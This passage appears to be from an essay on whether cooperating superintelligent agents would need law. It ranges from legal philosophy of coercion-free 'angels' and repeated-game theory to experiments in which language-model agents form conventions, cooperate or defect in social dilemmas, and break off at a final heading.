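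Lukina's *Angels, Demons, Us* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas. In the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas held that some people would have directed others even if no one had ever sinned, because many people left to themselves pursue different things, and somebody has to look after the common good. Raz and Aquinas disagreed about the nature of law, but Lukina argues that both thought morally perfect beings would need law to coordinate, and that both would say the same of demons.

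Some legal philosophers doubt that we can learn anything about law by imagining angels. Frederick Schauer, in *The Force of Law* (2015), argues that how central coercion is to law matters much more than whether law without coercion is possible. Kenneth Himma, in *Coercion and the Nature of Law* (2020), says that Raz begs the question by calling the angels' system law without argument.

Lucas Miotto defended the angels thought experiment in *From Angels to Humans*, which the legal theorist Brian Tamanaha reviewed in the online journal Jotwell in 2021. Miotto argued that angels might need rules about property, contracts, taxes and traffic, which make up much of human law. Andrei Marmor had objected that angels in prisoner's dilemmas would need coercion to escape them. Miotto replied that a law requiring cooperation would be enough, since angels obey the law. This solution would not work for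 the pi and paperclip agents, which have no habit of obeying the law.

In his review, Tamanaha raised a dilemma for Miotto. If the angels all know what is right and do it, it is hard to see why they would have disputes for a court to settle. If they disagree about what is right, some of them will disobey laws they think are wrong, and the legal system will need coercion after all.

The first half of the dilemma doesn't seem well supported. Tamanaha thinks angels could coordinate by following known rules, but no set of rules covers every case. For example, if the rule is that an asteroid belongs to whoever lands on it first, the angels will have to decide who gets it when two of them land at the same moment.

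The second half is close to Kavka's argument, and Raz's exclusionary reasons provide a partial answer. An angel can think a ruling is mistaken and still think it ought to obey, because disputes would never end if everyone obeyed only the rulings they agreed with. This is plausible when the court has given away some metal, but much less so when the angel believes the ruling will kill thousands of people. Few of us would call an angel wicked for resisting in that case, so moral perfection alone does not guarantee obedience.

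### What ordinary people call law

Himma claimed that the view of law as necessarily coercive "enjoys widespread support among laypersons", while Raz had claimed that everyone would recognise the angels' system as a legal one. Miotto and colleagues tested these claims in five studies with 1,140 people recruited online. Participants read a description of a society and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that it had a legal system.

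The angels had rules about government, taxes and traffic, and a small group of angels to settle disputes about them, but no penalties and nobody to enforce the rules. The researchers then replaced the angels with evil demons who cooperated with one another, to check whether people called the angels' system law only because they approved of angels. In a more detailed version, the rules ensured that the angels helped all living creatures equally, or that the demons tortured them equally.

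| Society without coercion | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Angels, first study | 4.44 |
| Angels, brief description | 4.32 |
| Demons, brief description | 4.12 |
| Angels, detailed description | 4.99 |
| Demons, detailed description | 4.67 |
| Humans after a terrorist attack has disabled the police and army | 4.74 |
| Peace-loving hippies led by gurus | 4.06 |

In the first study, 59 per cent of participants agreed that the angels had a legal system and 35 per cent disagreed. The difference between angels and demons was small, and it was not statistically significant in the brief version.

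Another study described ordinary human societies with or without penalties, officials to enforce the rules, and general compliance. Penalties affected participants' answers far more than enforcement or compliance did. The researchers suggest that participants doubted whether human law would work without penalties. In the terrorist attack story, solidarity kept most people obeying the rules, which addressed this doubt.

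When asked a more general question, people in the first study leaned slightly, on average, towards the view that only humans can have legal systems, although the same people leaned towards saying that the angels had one.

These results count against Himma's claim about laypersons, but they give Raz little support. Most of the averages are close to the midpoint, and a third of the first group disagreed with Raz. The researchers also excluded 104 of the 202 people they had recruited for that study because they failed attention checks, failures the researchers blame on confusing wording. The studies concern what people call law. They don't show whether angels would need it, because the angels in the descriptions already had rules and a way to settle disputes.

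### A common decision without police

People who bear each other no ill will don't need police to stop them from stealing. They may still need a way to make decisions together, and voting doesn't always produce a decision. For example, a vote might not settle whether three perfectly good agents should use an asteroid for shelters, use it for a telescope or leave it as a reserve.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
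|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | Shelters | Telescope | Reserve |
| **Agent B** | Telescope | Reserve | Shelters |
| **Agent C** | Reserve | Shelters | Telescope |

A and C prefer shelters to a telescope, A and B prefer a telescope to a reserve, and B and C prefer a reserve to shelters. Whichever option they choose, a majority would prefer another. They could vote on two options first and then compare the winner with the third, but the option left until last would always win. A would want to leave shelters until last, B the telescope and C the reserve. Greater intelligence would only help them see this sooner. They need a rule about the order of voting, or a lottery, and they all have to accept the result.

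It is unclear whether such a procedure would count as law. On Himma's view it would not, because it has no sanctions. Hart thought that a developed legal system combines rules about conduct with rules for identifying, changing and applying them. A single lottery between three agents falls well short of this and looks more like a contract. A system in which a thousand agents had an assembly to amend their rules and a panel to interpret them would come much closer.

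Hart said that people can accept a legal system out of long-term self-interest. Superintelligent agents would therefore not need to be morally perfect to have one, and a society of paperclip maximisers could have one too.

One part of Raz's account is harder for machines to satisfy. He held that a directive can have authority only if it is, or is at least presented as, someone's view of what its subjects ought to do. A program that assigned asteroids at random would not express anyone's view. But if the agents' assembly had ordered everyone to follow the program, that order could be law.

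Raz's angels would obey the assembly's rulings without sanctions, but the paperclip agent would obey only if doing so led to more paperclips. If a ruling didn't favour the agent, the assembly would have to give it some other incentive to obey.

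## When cooperation holds without a central enforcer

The paperclip agent needs an incentive to keep to a rule. The pi agent could provide one without an assembly, by refusing to cooperate with an agent that had cheated it. This works only if the two expect to meet again.

### Permanent retaliation

Suppose the two agents compete for a long series of asteroids, and each asteroid is a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. If both agents keep to their own halves, each gets 3. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one does, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. Each agent cooperates until the other defects, then defects at every later asteroid.

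Let δ be the weight an agent puts on the next asteroid compared with the present one. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 3 at the next asteroid is worth 2.7 now. The weight may be below 1 because the agent is impatient or because there may be no next asteroid. If both agents cooperate forever, each values the series at

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

An agent that defects at the first asteroid gets 5 once and 1 every time after that:

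5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both values by 1 − δ shows that cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2

So two agents with no impatience can cooperate if there is always at least an even chance of another asteroid. No central authority polices the boundary. The agents enforce it themselves through the threat of retaliation, which sustains cooperation even if neither ever has to carry it out. If neither could retaliate, each would go back to taking whatever it could.

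With permanent retaliation, one faulty sensor could end cooperation for good. The agents could instead defect for a fixed number of asteroids and then resume cooperating. A cheat gains 2 at once and loses 2 at each asteroid during the punishment. Two asteroids of punishment are enough if δ + δ² is at least 1, which requires a δ of at least about 0.62. Three are enough if δ is at least about 0.54. One is never quite enough, because the loss comes later than the gain.

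Even when δ is high enough, an agent may not want to be the one who cooperates first. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, shows that repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. With the asteroid payoffs and a δ of 0.6, the choice between retaliating only when provoked and always defecting looks like this:

| | B retaliates only if provoked | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A retaliates only if provoked** | 7.5, 7.5 | 1.5, 6.5 |
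| **A always defects** | 6.5, 1.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Both matching cells are equilibria. A should start by cooperating only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. If δ rises to 0.9, a chance above 1 in 17 is enough. A longer future therefore reduces the trust the agents need but doesn't eliminate it.

### The folk theorem

Game theorists had long known that repetition could support cooperation in many games, a result they called the folk theorem because nobody was sure who first thought of it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a strong version. It covers any feasible outcome that gives every agent more, on average, than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. If the agents are patient enough, they have strategies that produce this outcome and that none of them would gain by abandoning,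 even after someone has cheated. At the asteroids, that lowest payoff is 1, because an agent that always defects gets at least that much.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The game has no fixed last round.
- The agents give enough weight to later rounds. How much is enough depends on the game and the outcome.
- Every agent sees what the others did.
- If there are three or more agents, it must be possible to change one agent's payoff without changing everybody else's in step.

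The last condition is there because punishing someone can lower the punisher's own payoff, so punishers need a reason to do it. Two agents can punish each other for a while and start again if either stops early. With more agents, Fudenberg and Maskin give slightly higher payoffs afterwards to those who carried out a punishment. They also describe a game in which three players always receive the same payoff, so nobody can reward the punishers without rewarding the offender too. Any two players could hold the third to 0, but no equilibrium with believable threats gives any player less than 1/4.

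If everyone knows which round is last, nobody can punish a defection in that round, so the threats fail from the last round backward, as Rex's did in Hodgson's example. But Fudenberg and Maskin show that cooperation can last for most of a long game with a known end if each player thinks there is even a small chance that the other is "crazy", meaning built to reward cooperation and punish cheating regardless of the payoffs. Designers could build such an agent deliberately.

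Agents can also cooperate without seeing one another's actions perfectly. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) extended the theorem to agents that see only a public signal, such as a dust cloud that sometimes appears when someone has been mining. The central condition is that deviations by different agents must produce different patterns of signals. If the dust looks the same whoever mined, the agents may not know whom to punish.

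### What superintelligence helps and what it may undo

Memory is the simplest of the conditions that superintelligence might make easier to meet. Two agents gain little from a perfect memory, because an agent that retaliates forever has to remember only whether the other has ever cheated, but a million agents that keep track of one another gain much more.

An agent's patience depends on what it wants. The pi agent cares equally about a digit computed now and one computed in a century, so its δ is less than 1 only because its dealings might end. But somebody could build an equally intelligent agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible by Friday, and threats about next week would not deter it.

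Better monitoring raises δ by shortening the time during which a cheat profits. Suppose the agents' dealings have a 10 per cent chance of ending each year. If the agents inspect each other every month and can respond at once, δ from one inspection to the next is about 0.99. If they live four light years apart, a cheat faces no response for eight years, so δ is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, which is too low for cooperation at these payoffs. Superintelligent agents would also be better at hiding what they do, and it is hard to say whether inspectors or cheats would gain more.

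In a large group, a single measurement of the group's combined actions may not be enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose a thousand agents share a limit on waste heat, and one thermometer records the total with some error. An agent that exceeds its share barely changes the reading. Wolitzky (2022) explains in *Cooperation in Large Societies* that punishing the whole group after a bad reading works only if the agents are extremely patient. They do much better when each agent is measured separately.

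A decisive move would do the most damage, because retaliation deters an agent only if its victim survives to retaliate. Suppose a surprise defection has a probability *q* of disabling the other agent for good. The attacker gets 5 at once. If the attack succeeds it also gets 5 at every later asteroid, and if it fails it gets 1 at each of them. Repeating the earlier calculation gives

δ ≥ 1/(2(1 − *q*))

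With no chance of a decisive win, δ has to be at least the familiar 1/2. If *q* is one quarter, δ has to be at least two thirds. Once *q* reaches one half, no amount of patience is enough, because an even chance of lasting victory or lasting conflict is worth (5 + 1)/2 = 3 at each later asteroid, the same as peace, and the attacker has already gained 2 at the first one. So superintelligence could make retaliation more dependable between evenly matched agents and useless between others, depending on whether it favours attack or defence. Backups on several planets would presumably favour defence.

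### Cooperation among strangers

Two agents that meet repeatedly can punish each other. In a large population, an agent may never meet the same partner twice, so other agents have to do the punishing. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that self-interested agents can sustain cooperation this way, in one case even when each agent knows only what has happened to itself.

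In that case, each agent cooperates until somebody defects against it, and then defects against everyone it meets. If one of a thousand agents cheats, there are 2 defectors after the first round, then 4, then 8. After ten rounds there are roughly 640, and after twelve nearly everyone defects, including the original cheat's partners. A million agents would take only about ten rounds longer. But the cheat profits until the defections reach its own partners, so the agents have to be more patient than two agents would. With the asteroid payoffs and a thousand agents, δ has to be roughly 0.93 instead of 0.5.

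A victim of the first defection might not want to respond by defecting against others, because cooperating with partners who still cooperate would benefit it for a while and slow a collapse that will hurt it too. In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, Ellison (1994) found that agents who cannot recognise one another can still cooperate if they adjust the punishment. One adjustment is to restart cooperation from time to time, in response to a random signal that everyone can see. This also lets the population recover from a few accidental defections.

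Wolitzky reports work he did with Takuo Sugaya on populations of anonymous agents, each with a small chance of being built to always defect. If the population is large enough, nearly all agents end up defecting, however patient the ordinary ones are. An ordinary agent that defects hardly changes what anyone else does, because nobody can tell whether there are, say, 50 built-in defectors or 51. This seems a serious problem for artificial agents, since a program that always defects is about the easiest one to write.

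Agents that recognise one another can get round the problem by treating each partner separately, but only if each pair meets often. Otherwise they need news about strangers. Gossip can provide it, and superintelligent agents could gossip very efficiently. A record of whether each of a million agents is in good standing, at one bit per agent, takes up 125 kilobytes. The news also has to be true. Wolitzky describes evidence that eBay sellers retaliated against buyers who gave them bad ratings by rating those buyers badly. In 2008 eBay changed its system so that only sellers received ratings.

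A shared register of past behaviour is another option, but it has to record the right things. Suppose it lists only each agent's own choices. Cooperating with an honest partner costs 2, because defecting would bring 5 instead of 3, so a clean record must be worth at least 2 to an agent. Cooperating with a known cheat who will defect costs only 1. An agent would therefore rather cooperate with the cheat than damage its own record, and nobody punishes the cheat. If the register shows what both sides did, it can avoid this. A record might stay clean as long as every deal ended with both cooperating or both defecting. Punishing a cheat then costs nothing, and δ need only be 1/2 again. (An agent that cooperated and got cheated would lose its clean record too, which seems unfair, but with this rule nobody gains by cheating it.)

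Software agents could also abandon a bad record by starting again under a new name. Wolitzky discusses a remedy from research on online markets, which is to give newcomers worse terms until they have established themselves. This makes a new name less attractive, but honest newcomers get the worse terms too.

The register is a central institution but not a central enforcer, because it only provides information to agents, who do the punishing themselves. Human groups have managed with something similar. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky mention the example of the medieval Maghribi traders and their overseas agents.

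### Conventions that nobody designs

The agents also need to agree on what counts as cheating, which can depend on where one half of an asteroid ends. This agreement can grow out of precedent without anyone deciding it. *The Economics of Convention* (Young, 1996) illustrates how conventions form and displace one another with European rules about which side of the road to drive on, which often grew out of accumulated precedents.

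Gilbert doubted that perfect reasoners could get from precedent to a shared expectation. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, showed that agents can do it with very little reasoning and no common knowledge. In his model, a few agents from a large population play a game each round. Each looks at a sample of what others did before and chooses the best reply to it. In a wide range of games, everyone eventually plays the same equilibrium. If agents occasionally make mistakes, the population sometimes switches to another equilibrium. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, similarly found that continuing mistakes drastically reduce the number of equilibria that survive in the long run.

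The equilibrium that survives isn't always the best one. Skyrms illustrates this with a stag hunt in which a hare is worth 3 and a share of a stag is worth 4.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Hunting stag is better than hunting hare only if the partner is more than 75 per cent likely to hunt stag too. Suppose each agent looks at ten past choices, everyone has been hunting stag, and agents choose wrongly 1 per cent of the time. If three of the ten choices were mistakes, stag appears to be worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, less than the 3 from hare, so the agent hunts hare. Other agents may then see that choice among their ten and switch to hare too. If everyone has been hunting hare, an agent needs to see eight mistaken stag hunts before it switches.

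A sample of ten contains at least three mistakes about once in 9,000 samples, and at least eight less than once in 200 trillion. The population can therefore switch from stag to hare fairly easily but almost never switches back, so it spends nearly all its time hunting hare, although every agent would be better off if they all hunted stag. In games with two players and two options each, the option that prevails in the long run is essentially the one *The Evolution of Conventions* calls risk dominant. In a symmetric game like this one, that is the best choice for an agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to choose either option, which here is hare, worth 3 on average compared with 2 for stag.

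This result might not tell us much about superintelligent agents. If they made mistakes once in a million choices, even the easy switch could take longer than the agents last. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) also cites a proof by James Bergin and Barton Lipman that the process can select any stable state if some mistakes are suitably more likely than others. Young's agents also look only at the past. Young's later review, *The Evolution of Social Norms* (2015), defends this as reasonable for large populations, where one agent can rarely change the outcome, but adds that in small groups a prominent member may be able to lead everyone to a better norm. A superintelligent agent among a few peers might well hunt stag at a loss for a while to persuade the rest to join.

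Choosing partners also helps sustain cooperation. In a model that Skyrms developed with Robin Pemantle, agents become more likely to return to partners with whom they did well. Stag hunters learn to hunt with other stag hunters, and if agents occasionally copy whoever is most successful, the hare hunters gradually switch to hunting stag. They switch only if agents change partners faster than strategies. If agents respond to their last partner's choice instead of copying success, the population splits into stag hunters and hare hunters who never meet.

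### Stable arrangements that waste resources

A norm can survive for a long time even if it harms the people who follow it. Young's examples include duelling and the binding of girls' feet in China, which lasted for centuries and then almost vanished within a generation. People went along because anyone who refused alone would have lost their honour or a chance to marry.

Waste can persist even without social pressure. A. C. Pigou gave an example with two roads in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). In a modern version, many drivers travel between the same two towns. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes *x* hours if a fraction *x* of the drivers use it. It never takes more than an hour, so every driver uses it, and the average journey takes an hour. If half the drivers used each road, the wide road would still take an hour, but the narrow one would take half an hour, and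 the average would fall to 3/4 of an hour. No other split gives a lower average, because the average is 1 − *x* + *x*², which is lowest when *x* is one half.

These drivers know all the delays, and none of them could save time by changing roads, so more intelligent drivers would make the same choices. The better split between the roads makes nobody slower, but it isn't self-enforcing in a single trip, because anyone on the wide road can save nearly half an hour by switching. A toll on the narrow road equal to the value of half an hour would remove the incentive to switch. A rota would also work if something kept drivers to it. Copies of one agent that cared only about total travel time would split between the roads without a toll or an enforced rota.

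Computer scientists call the ratio between the worst equilibrium and the best possible result the price of anarchy. Here it is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* (2002) that it never exceeds 4/3 in any road network where the delay on each road is a constant plus a multiple of its traffic.

A short proof uses *f* for the selfish traffic on a road, *g* for the traffic on it under the best plan, and *af* + *b* for its delay. Selfish drivers already take the quickest routes, so at the present delays the best plan's routes would take at least as long in total:

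Σ*f*(*af* + *b*) ≤ Σ*g*(*af* + *b*) = Σ*g*(*ag* + *b*) + Σ*ag*(*f* − *g*)

Because *g*(*f* − *g*) is never more than *f*²/4, the last sum is at most a quarter of the selfish total. So the selfish total is at most the best total plus a quarter of itself, which makes it at most 4/3 of the best total.

A loss of that size might not be worth making rules to prevent, but the loss grows when congestion sets in more suddenly. If the narrow road takes *x*¹⁰ hours, everyone still uses it and takes an hour, while the best split averages about 17 minutes.

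### Many possible bargains

Agents that only need to match, as with the radio channels, can keep a convention without any threats. Agents with conflicting goals can cooperate without a central enforcer if:

- they expect to keep dealing with one another, and nobody knows which deal will be the last;
- they care enough about later deals, which for two agents at the asteroids means a δ of at least 1/2;
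- they find out quickly who has cheated, from their own observations, from gossip or from a reliable record;
- those who are supposed to punish cheats do at least as well by punishing them as by letting them off;
- no agent has a good chance of winning outright by surprise;
- each has enough reason to think that the others will cooperate too.

Even if all this holds, the agents still have to agree on one of many possible arrangements. Suppose the pi agent always cooperates, while the paperclip agent cooperates at every other asteroid and takes everything at the rest. On average the pi agent gets 1.5 and the paperclip agent gets 4. Both do better than the 1 they would get from permanent conflict, so if they are patient enough, the threat of retaliation can uphold this bargain as well as an equal one. It could also uphold the same bargain with the roles reversed, or a deal in which the paperclip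 agent cooperated only slightly more than a third of the time, and permanent conflict is itself an equilibrium.

The folk theorem allows all of these outcomes but doesn't determine which one occurs. Wolitzky notes that Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis call this the problem of the "missing choreographer", since the theorem assumes that the agents have somehow already agreed on which equilibrium to play. The pi agent would accept 1.5 if its only alternative were 1, but it has every reason to hold out for 3, and the paperclip agent has every reason to insist on 4.

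## What experiments with artificial agents show

The folk theorem leaves open which arrangement a group of agents will reach. Researchers have built groups of artificial agents and observed which arrangements they reach. None of these agents is superintelligent, and the most capable ones learned from human writing. The experiments can still test some claims in the dispute, for example that conventions need no designer and that better reasoning doesn't lead agents to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

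### Laws for robots

In 1995 the computer scientists Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied how designers could write "social laws" for robots before the robots start work. A social law forbids certain actions in certain situations, as a traffic rule might forbid a robot to enter a lane from the wrong end. The law must forbid enough to prevent collisions without stopping any robot from getting where it needs to go. A useful law lets every robot reach its goals as long as they all obey it.

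They proved that finding a useful law is, in general, an NP-complete problem. Checking a proposed law is fairly quick, but every known general method of finding one takes exponentially longer as the problem grows. A law that allows or forbids each of 100 moves could take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, and an agent that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years to try them all. Most computer scientists believe that no fast general method exists. If they are right, a superintelligent agent couldn't find one either. Practical cases are often much easier than the worst case, but even a superintelligent agent might prefer to keep a law that already works rather than search for a better one.

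In 1997 Shoham and Tennenholtz studied whether agents could reach a convention without a designer choosing it for them. The agents met random partners in a coordination game, and each used whichever action had earned it the most so far, without reasoning about the others. In games like the one with two radio channels, the whole population eventually settled on one convention.

### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

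Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar experiment with language models. A typical group had 24 agents, all copies of one model. The software repeatedly picked two agents at random and had each choose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last five interactions. The instructions described a game with one other player and didn't mention a group, so no agent had a reason to aim for agreement across the group.

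The experiments used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three of Meta's Llama models. With every model, groups began by using several letters and settled on one, and all but the groups of the oldest model, Llama 2, did so by about the fifteenth round. Llama 3 groups of 200 also agreed in about as many rounds, and so did groups that could choose from the whole alphabet. Far simpler agents in a mathematical model follow much the same course, so this kind of agreement doesn't take much intelligence.

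To reach agreement, though, agents need more than the obvious rule of keeping a choice that worked and switching one that failed. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent kept its first choice 99.4 per cent of the time if it had matched its partner's, and switched 97.3 per cent of the time if it had not. Agents that always did this would never agree, because when an agent using Q meets one using M, both switch, and the group still has as many of each as before. Agreement must come from the exceptions and from what agents do after several interactions.

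A bias also emerged once the agents had interacted. With no history, Llama 3.1 chose M 5,079 times out of 10,000, which is consistent with no preference. But an agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. All 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M. Nobody could have predicted this by testing the agents individually before they interacted.

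Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn conventions. They started with groups that had already agreed on one letter and added a "committed minority" of agents that always used the other.

| Model | Groups that settled on the favoured letter | Committed agents needed to overturn the favoured letter | Committed agents needed to overturn the other letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
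| Llama 3 | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

The evidence of bias is weakest for Claude, since a fair coin tossed 40 times gives a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8 per cent of the time. In an earlier experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent. The figures for the models vary too much to suggest a general threshold, but they suggest that a few stubborn agents can sometimes change a convention for everybody.

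The Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q even when nobody was trying to make them. The convention was self-enforcing, because no agent could gain by abandoning it on its own, but that keeps a convention stable only when agents choose their best reply. These agents sometimes did not, and their lapses favoured one convention over the other, as in Young's model of occasional mistakes. Some also took a loss on purpose to lower their partner's score, although both players always got the same payoff. Superintelligent agents would presumably do such things less often, which would make both good and bad conventions more stable.

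All the agents in a group were copies that shared a language, and the researchers gave them the list of letters. The pi and paperclip agents might have neither advantage.

### Does more reasoning bring more cooperation?

Unlike the letter game, the games in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) let a player gain by cheating. Li and Shirado compared models that answer directly with reasoning models, which first work through intermediate steps.

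In one public goods game, each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them in a common pot. The pot doubles and the players share it equally. A player who contributes gets back only 50 of its own 100 points, but if all four contribute, each ends up with 200. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in 33 per cent of trials when the researchers made it write out 15 steps of reasoning first. They also compared pairs of models from four companies in single games.

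| Model | Cooperates in prisoner's dilemma | Contributes in public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking (reasoning) | 96% | 93% |

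Reasoning lowered cooperation in every pair. It nearly eliminated cooperation in Google's model but made little difference to Anthropic's, while DeepSeek-V3 mostly defected even without reasoning. How each company trained its model seems to matter at least as much as whether the model reasons.

Defecting earns more points in a single prisoner's dilemma, so it isn't obvious that the reasoning models did anything wrong. But Li and Shirado described the game and asked for a choice without telling the models to earn points, so each model had to supply its own aim. A model that gave equal weight to both players' points could reason perfectly and cooperate every time, because the game would not be a prisoner's dilemma for it.

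Li and Shirado also tested whether models would give up points to uphold a norm. When one player took points from another, a bystander could remove 30 points from the taker by giving up 6 of its own. GPT-4o did this in 98 per cent of trials and the reasoning model o1 in 59 per cent. In the DeepSeek and Claude pairs, however, reasoning made punishment more common, so reasoning had no consistent effect on enforcement.

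Groups of four then played ten rounds of the public goods game. Groups of only GPT-4o agents kept cooperating at a very high rate, while groups of only o1 agents cooperated about 20 per cent of the time. In groups with two of each, the rate began at 57.5 per cent and fell below 50. The o1 agents earned more than the GPT-4o agents in their group, but groups with more o1 agents earned less. The agents were told only that future interactions were uncertain, so they couldn't work out at the start whether building trust was worthwhile.

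Among newer models, the contrast between those that reason first and those that don't has largely disappeared. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four social dilemmas. In games played only once, the newer models defected nearly every time, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o, the oldest, still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. But the researchers told every model to maximise its own points, so the result mainly shows that newer models understand the games and follow that instruction.

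*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several models cooperated more than people did and kept doing so when the strategic context changed. Prompts meant to reduce explicit game-theoretic reasoning didn't remove the difference.

These results are hard to reconcile if cooperation depends on intelligence, but they make more sense if it depends on the goals a model gets from its designers and users. This is roughly what one would expect from Bostrom's view of intelligence and goals.

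### When a longer memory hurts

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Curse* that a longer memory can destroy cooperation between agents, even though a perfect memory should help them keep track of cheats. They had seven models play copies of themselves in the prisoner's dilemma and three other games for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80. The researchers told the agents to aim for long-term rewards. The agents also knew that each round had a 99 per cent chance of leading to another, which should be more than enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

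In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the model was shown more past rounds. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, for example, cooperated 92 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when shown two past rounds, but only 21 per cent when shown 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95 per cent or more.

Liu and colleagues think that a stray defection provokes retaliation, and that both stay in the record the agents see for many rounds, making further defection more likely. To test whether the record's length was the problem, they replaced it with an equally long invented history of cooperation, and cooperation largely recovered. Cooperation also often fell less when the agents didn't reason step by step before choosing.

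Liu and colleagues then trained one small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points, depending on the game. But 98 per cent of the examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have learned to cooperate as well as to look ahead. They acknowledge that their method makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

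One faulty sensor causes a similar collapse among agents that retaliate forever. Agents that forget nothing may therefore need a rule for when an old offence stops counting. People need such a rule less because they forget some offences. Superintelligent agents might handle stray defections much better than these fairly small models. But even a perfect reasoner would need to know how long the other agent meant to keep retaliating, and several lengths of time could each be an equilibrium.

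### Shared resources and sanctions

Suppose five agents share a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave at the end of each month doubles, up to 100 tonnes. Each agent can take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If each takes 15 tonnes, the remaining 25 grow to 50, and the same catch would empty the lake the next month.

Giorgio Piatti and colleagues put groups of language models in charge of resources like this in a simulation called GovSim (2024). According to *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the smaller models in that study consistently used up the resource despite good intentions. Piatti and colleagues found that communication between the agents was important to success, and that groups did better when the agents considered what would happen if everyone took as much as they did, which philosophers call universalisation. A more capable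 agent could work out the limit of 10 tonnes without being prompted to consider this, but it would still need some reason to think that the other four would stop at 10.

Sanctions can supply that reason, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested whether models would choose to have them. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pot, which grew by 60 per cent before the members shared it. In one group, members could afterwards spend a token to give another member one token or to take three away. The other group had no sanctions. If everyone contributed everything, each agent earned 52 tokens a round, and if nobody contributed, each earned 40. (Both totals include another 20 tokens that agents could spend on sanctions or keep.)

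| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 or less | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 48.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 45.7 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
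| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 37.0 |

The researchers conclude that reasoning models struggle to cooperate, and o1-mini did. It tended to leave the group that had sanctions and then write that nothing in the other group stopped it from keeping its tokens. But o3-mini contributed more on average at higher levels of reasoning effort. The high-effort figures come from a single run, so the trend may not hold up.

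That run also shows how much enforcement can reduce earnings. An average contribution of 12.6 should have produced earnings of about 47.5 tokens, but the agents earned 37, less than if nobody had contributed. Giving a token to another agent leaves the total unchanged, while each punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. The missing 10.5 tokens therefore amount to between two and three punishments per agent in every round. GPT-4o never punished anybody and earned the most of any model, though it contributed only slightly more than high-effort o3-mini.

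People who played a similar game in 2006 contributed 18.3 tokens on average and punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every model rewarded more often than it punished. The researchers wonder whether the models understand deterrence or just prefer positive interactions. Superintelligent agents might rarely need to punish if the threat of punishment was credible, but an agent that rarely punished only because it was friendly would be easy for a less friendly agent to exploit.

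### What the models had already read

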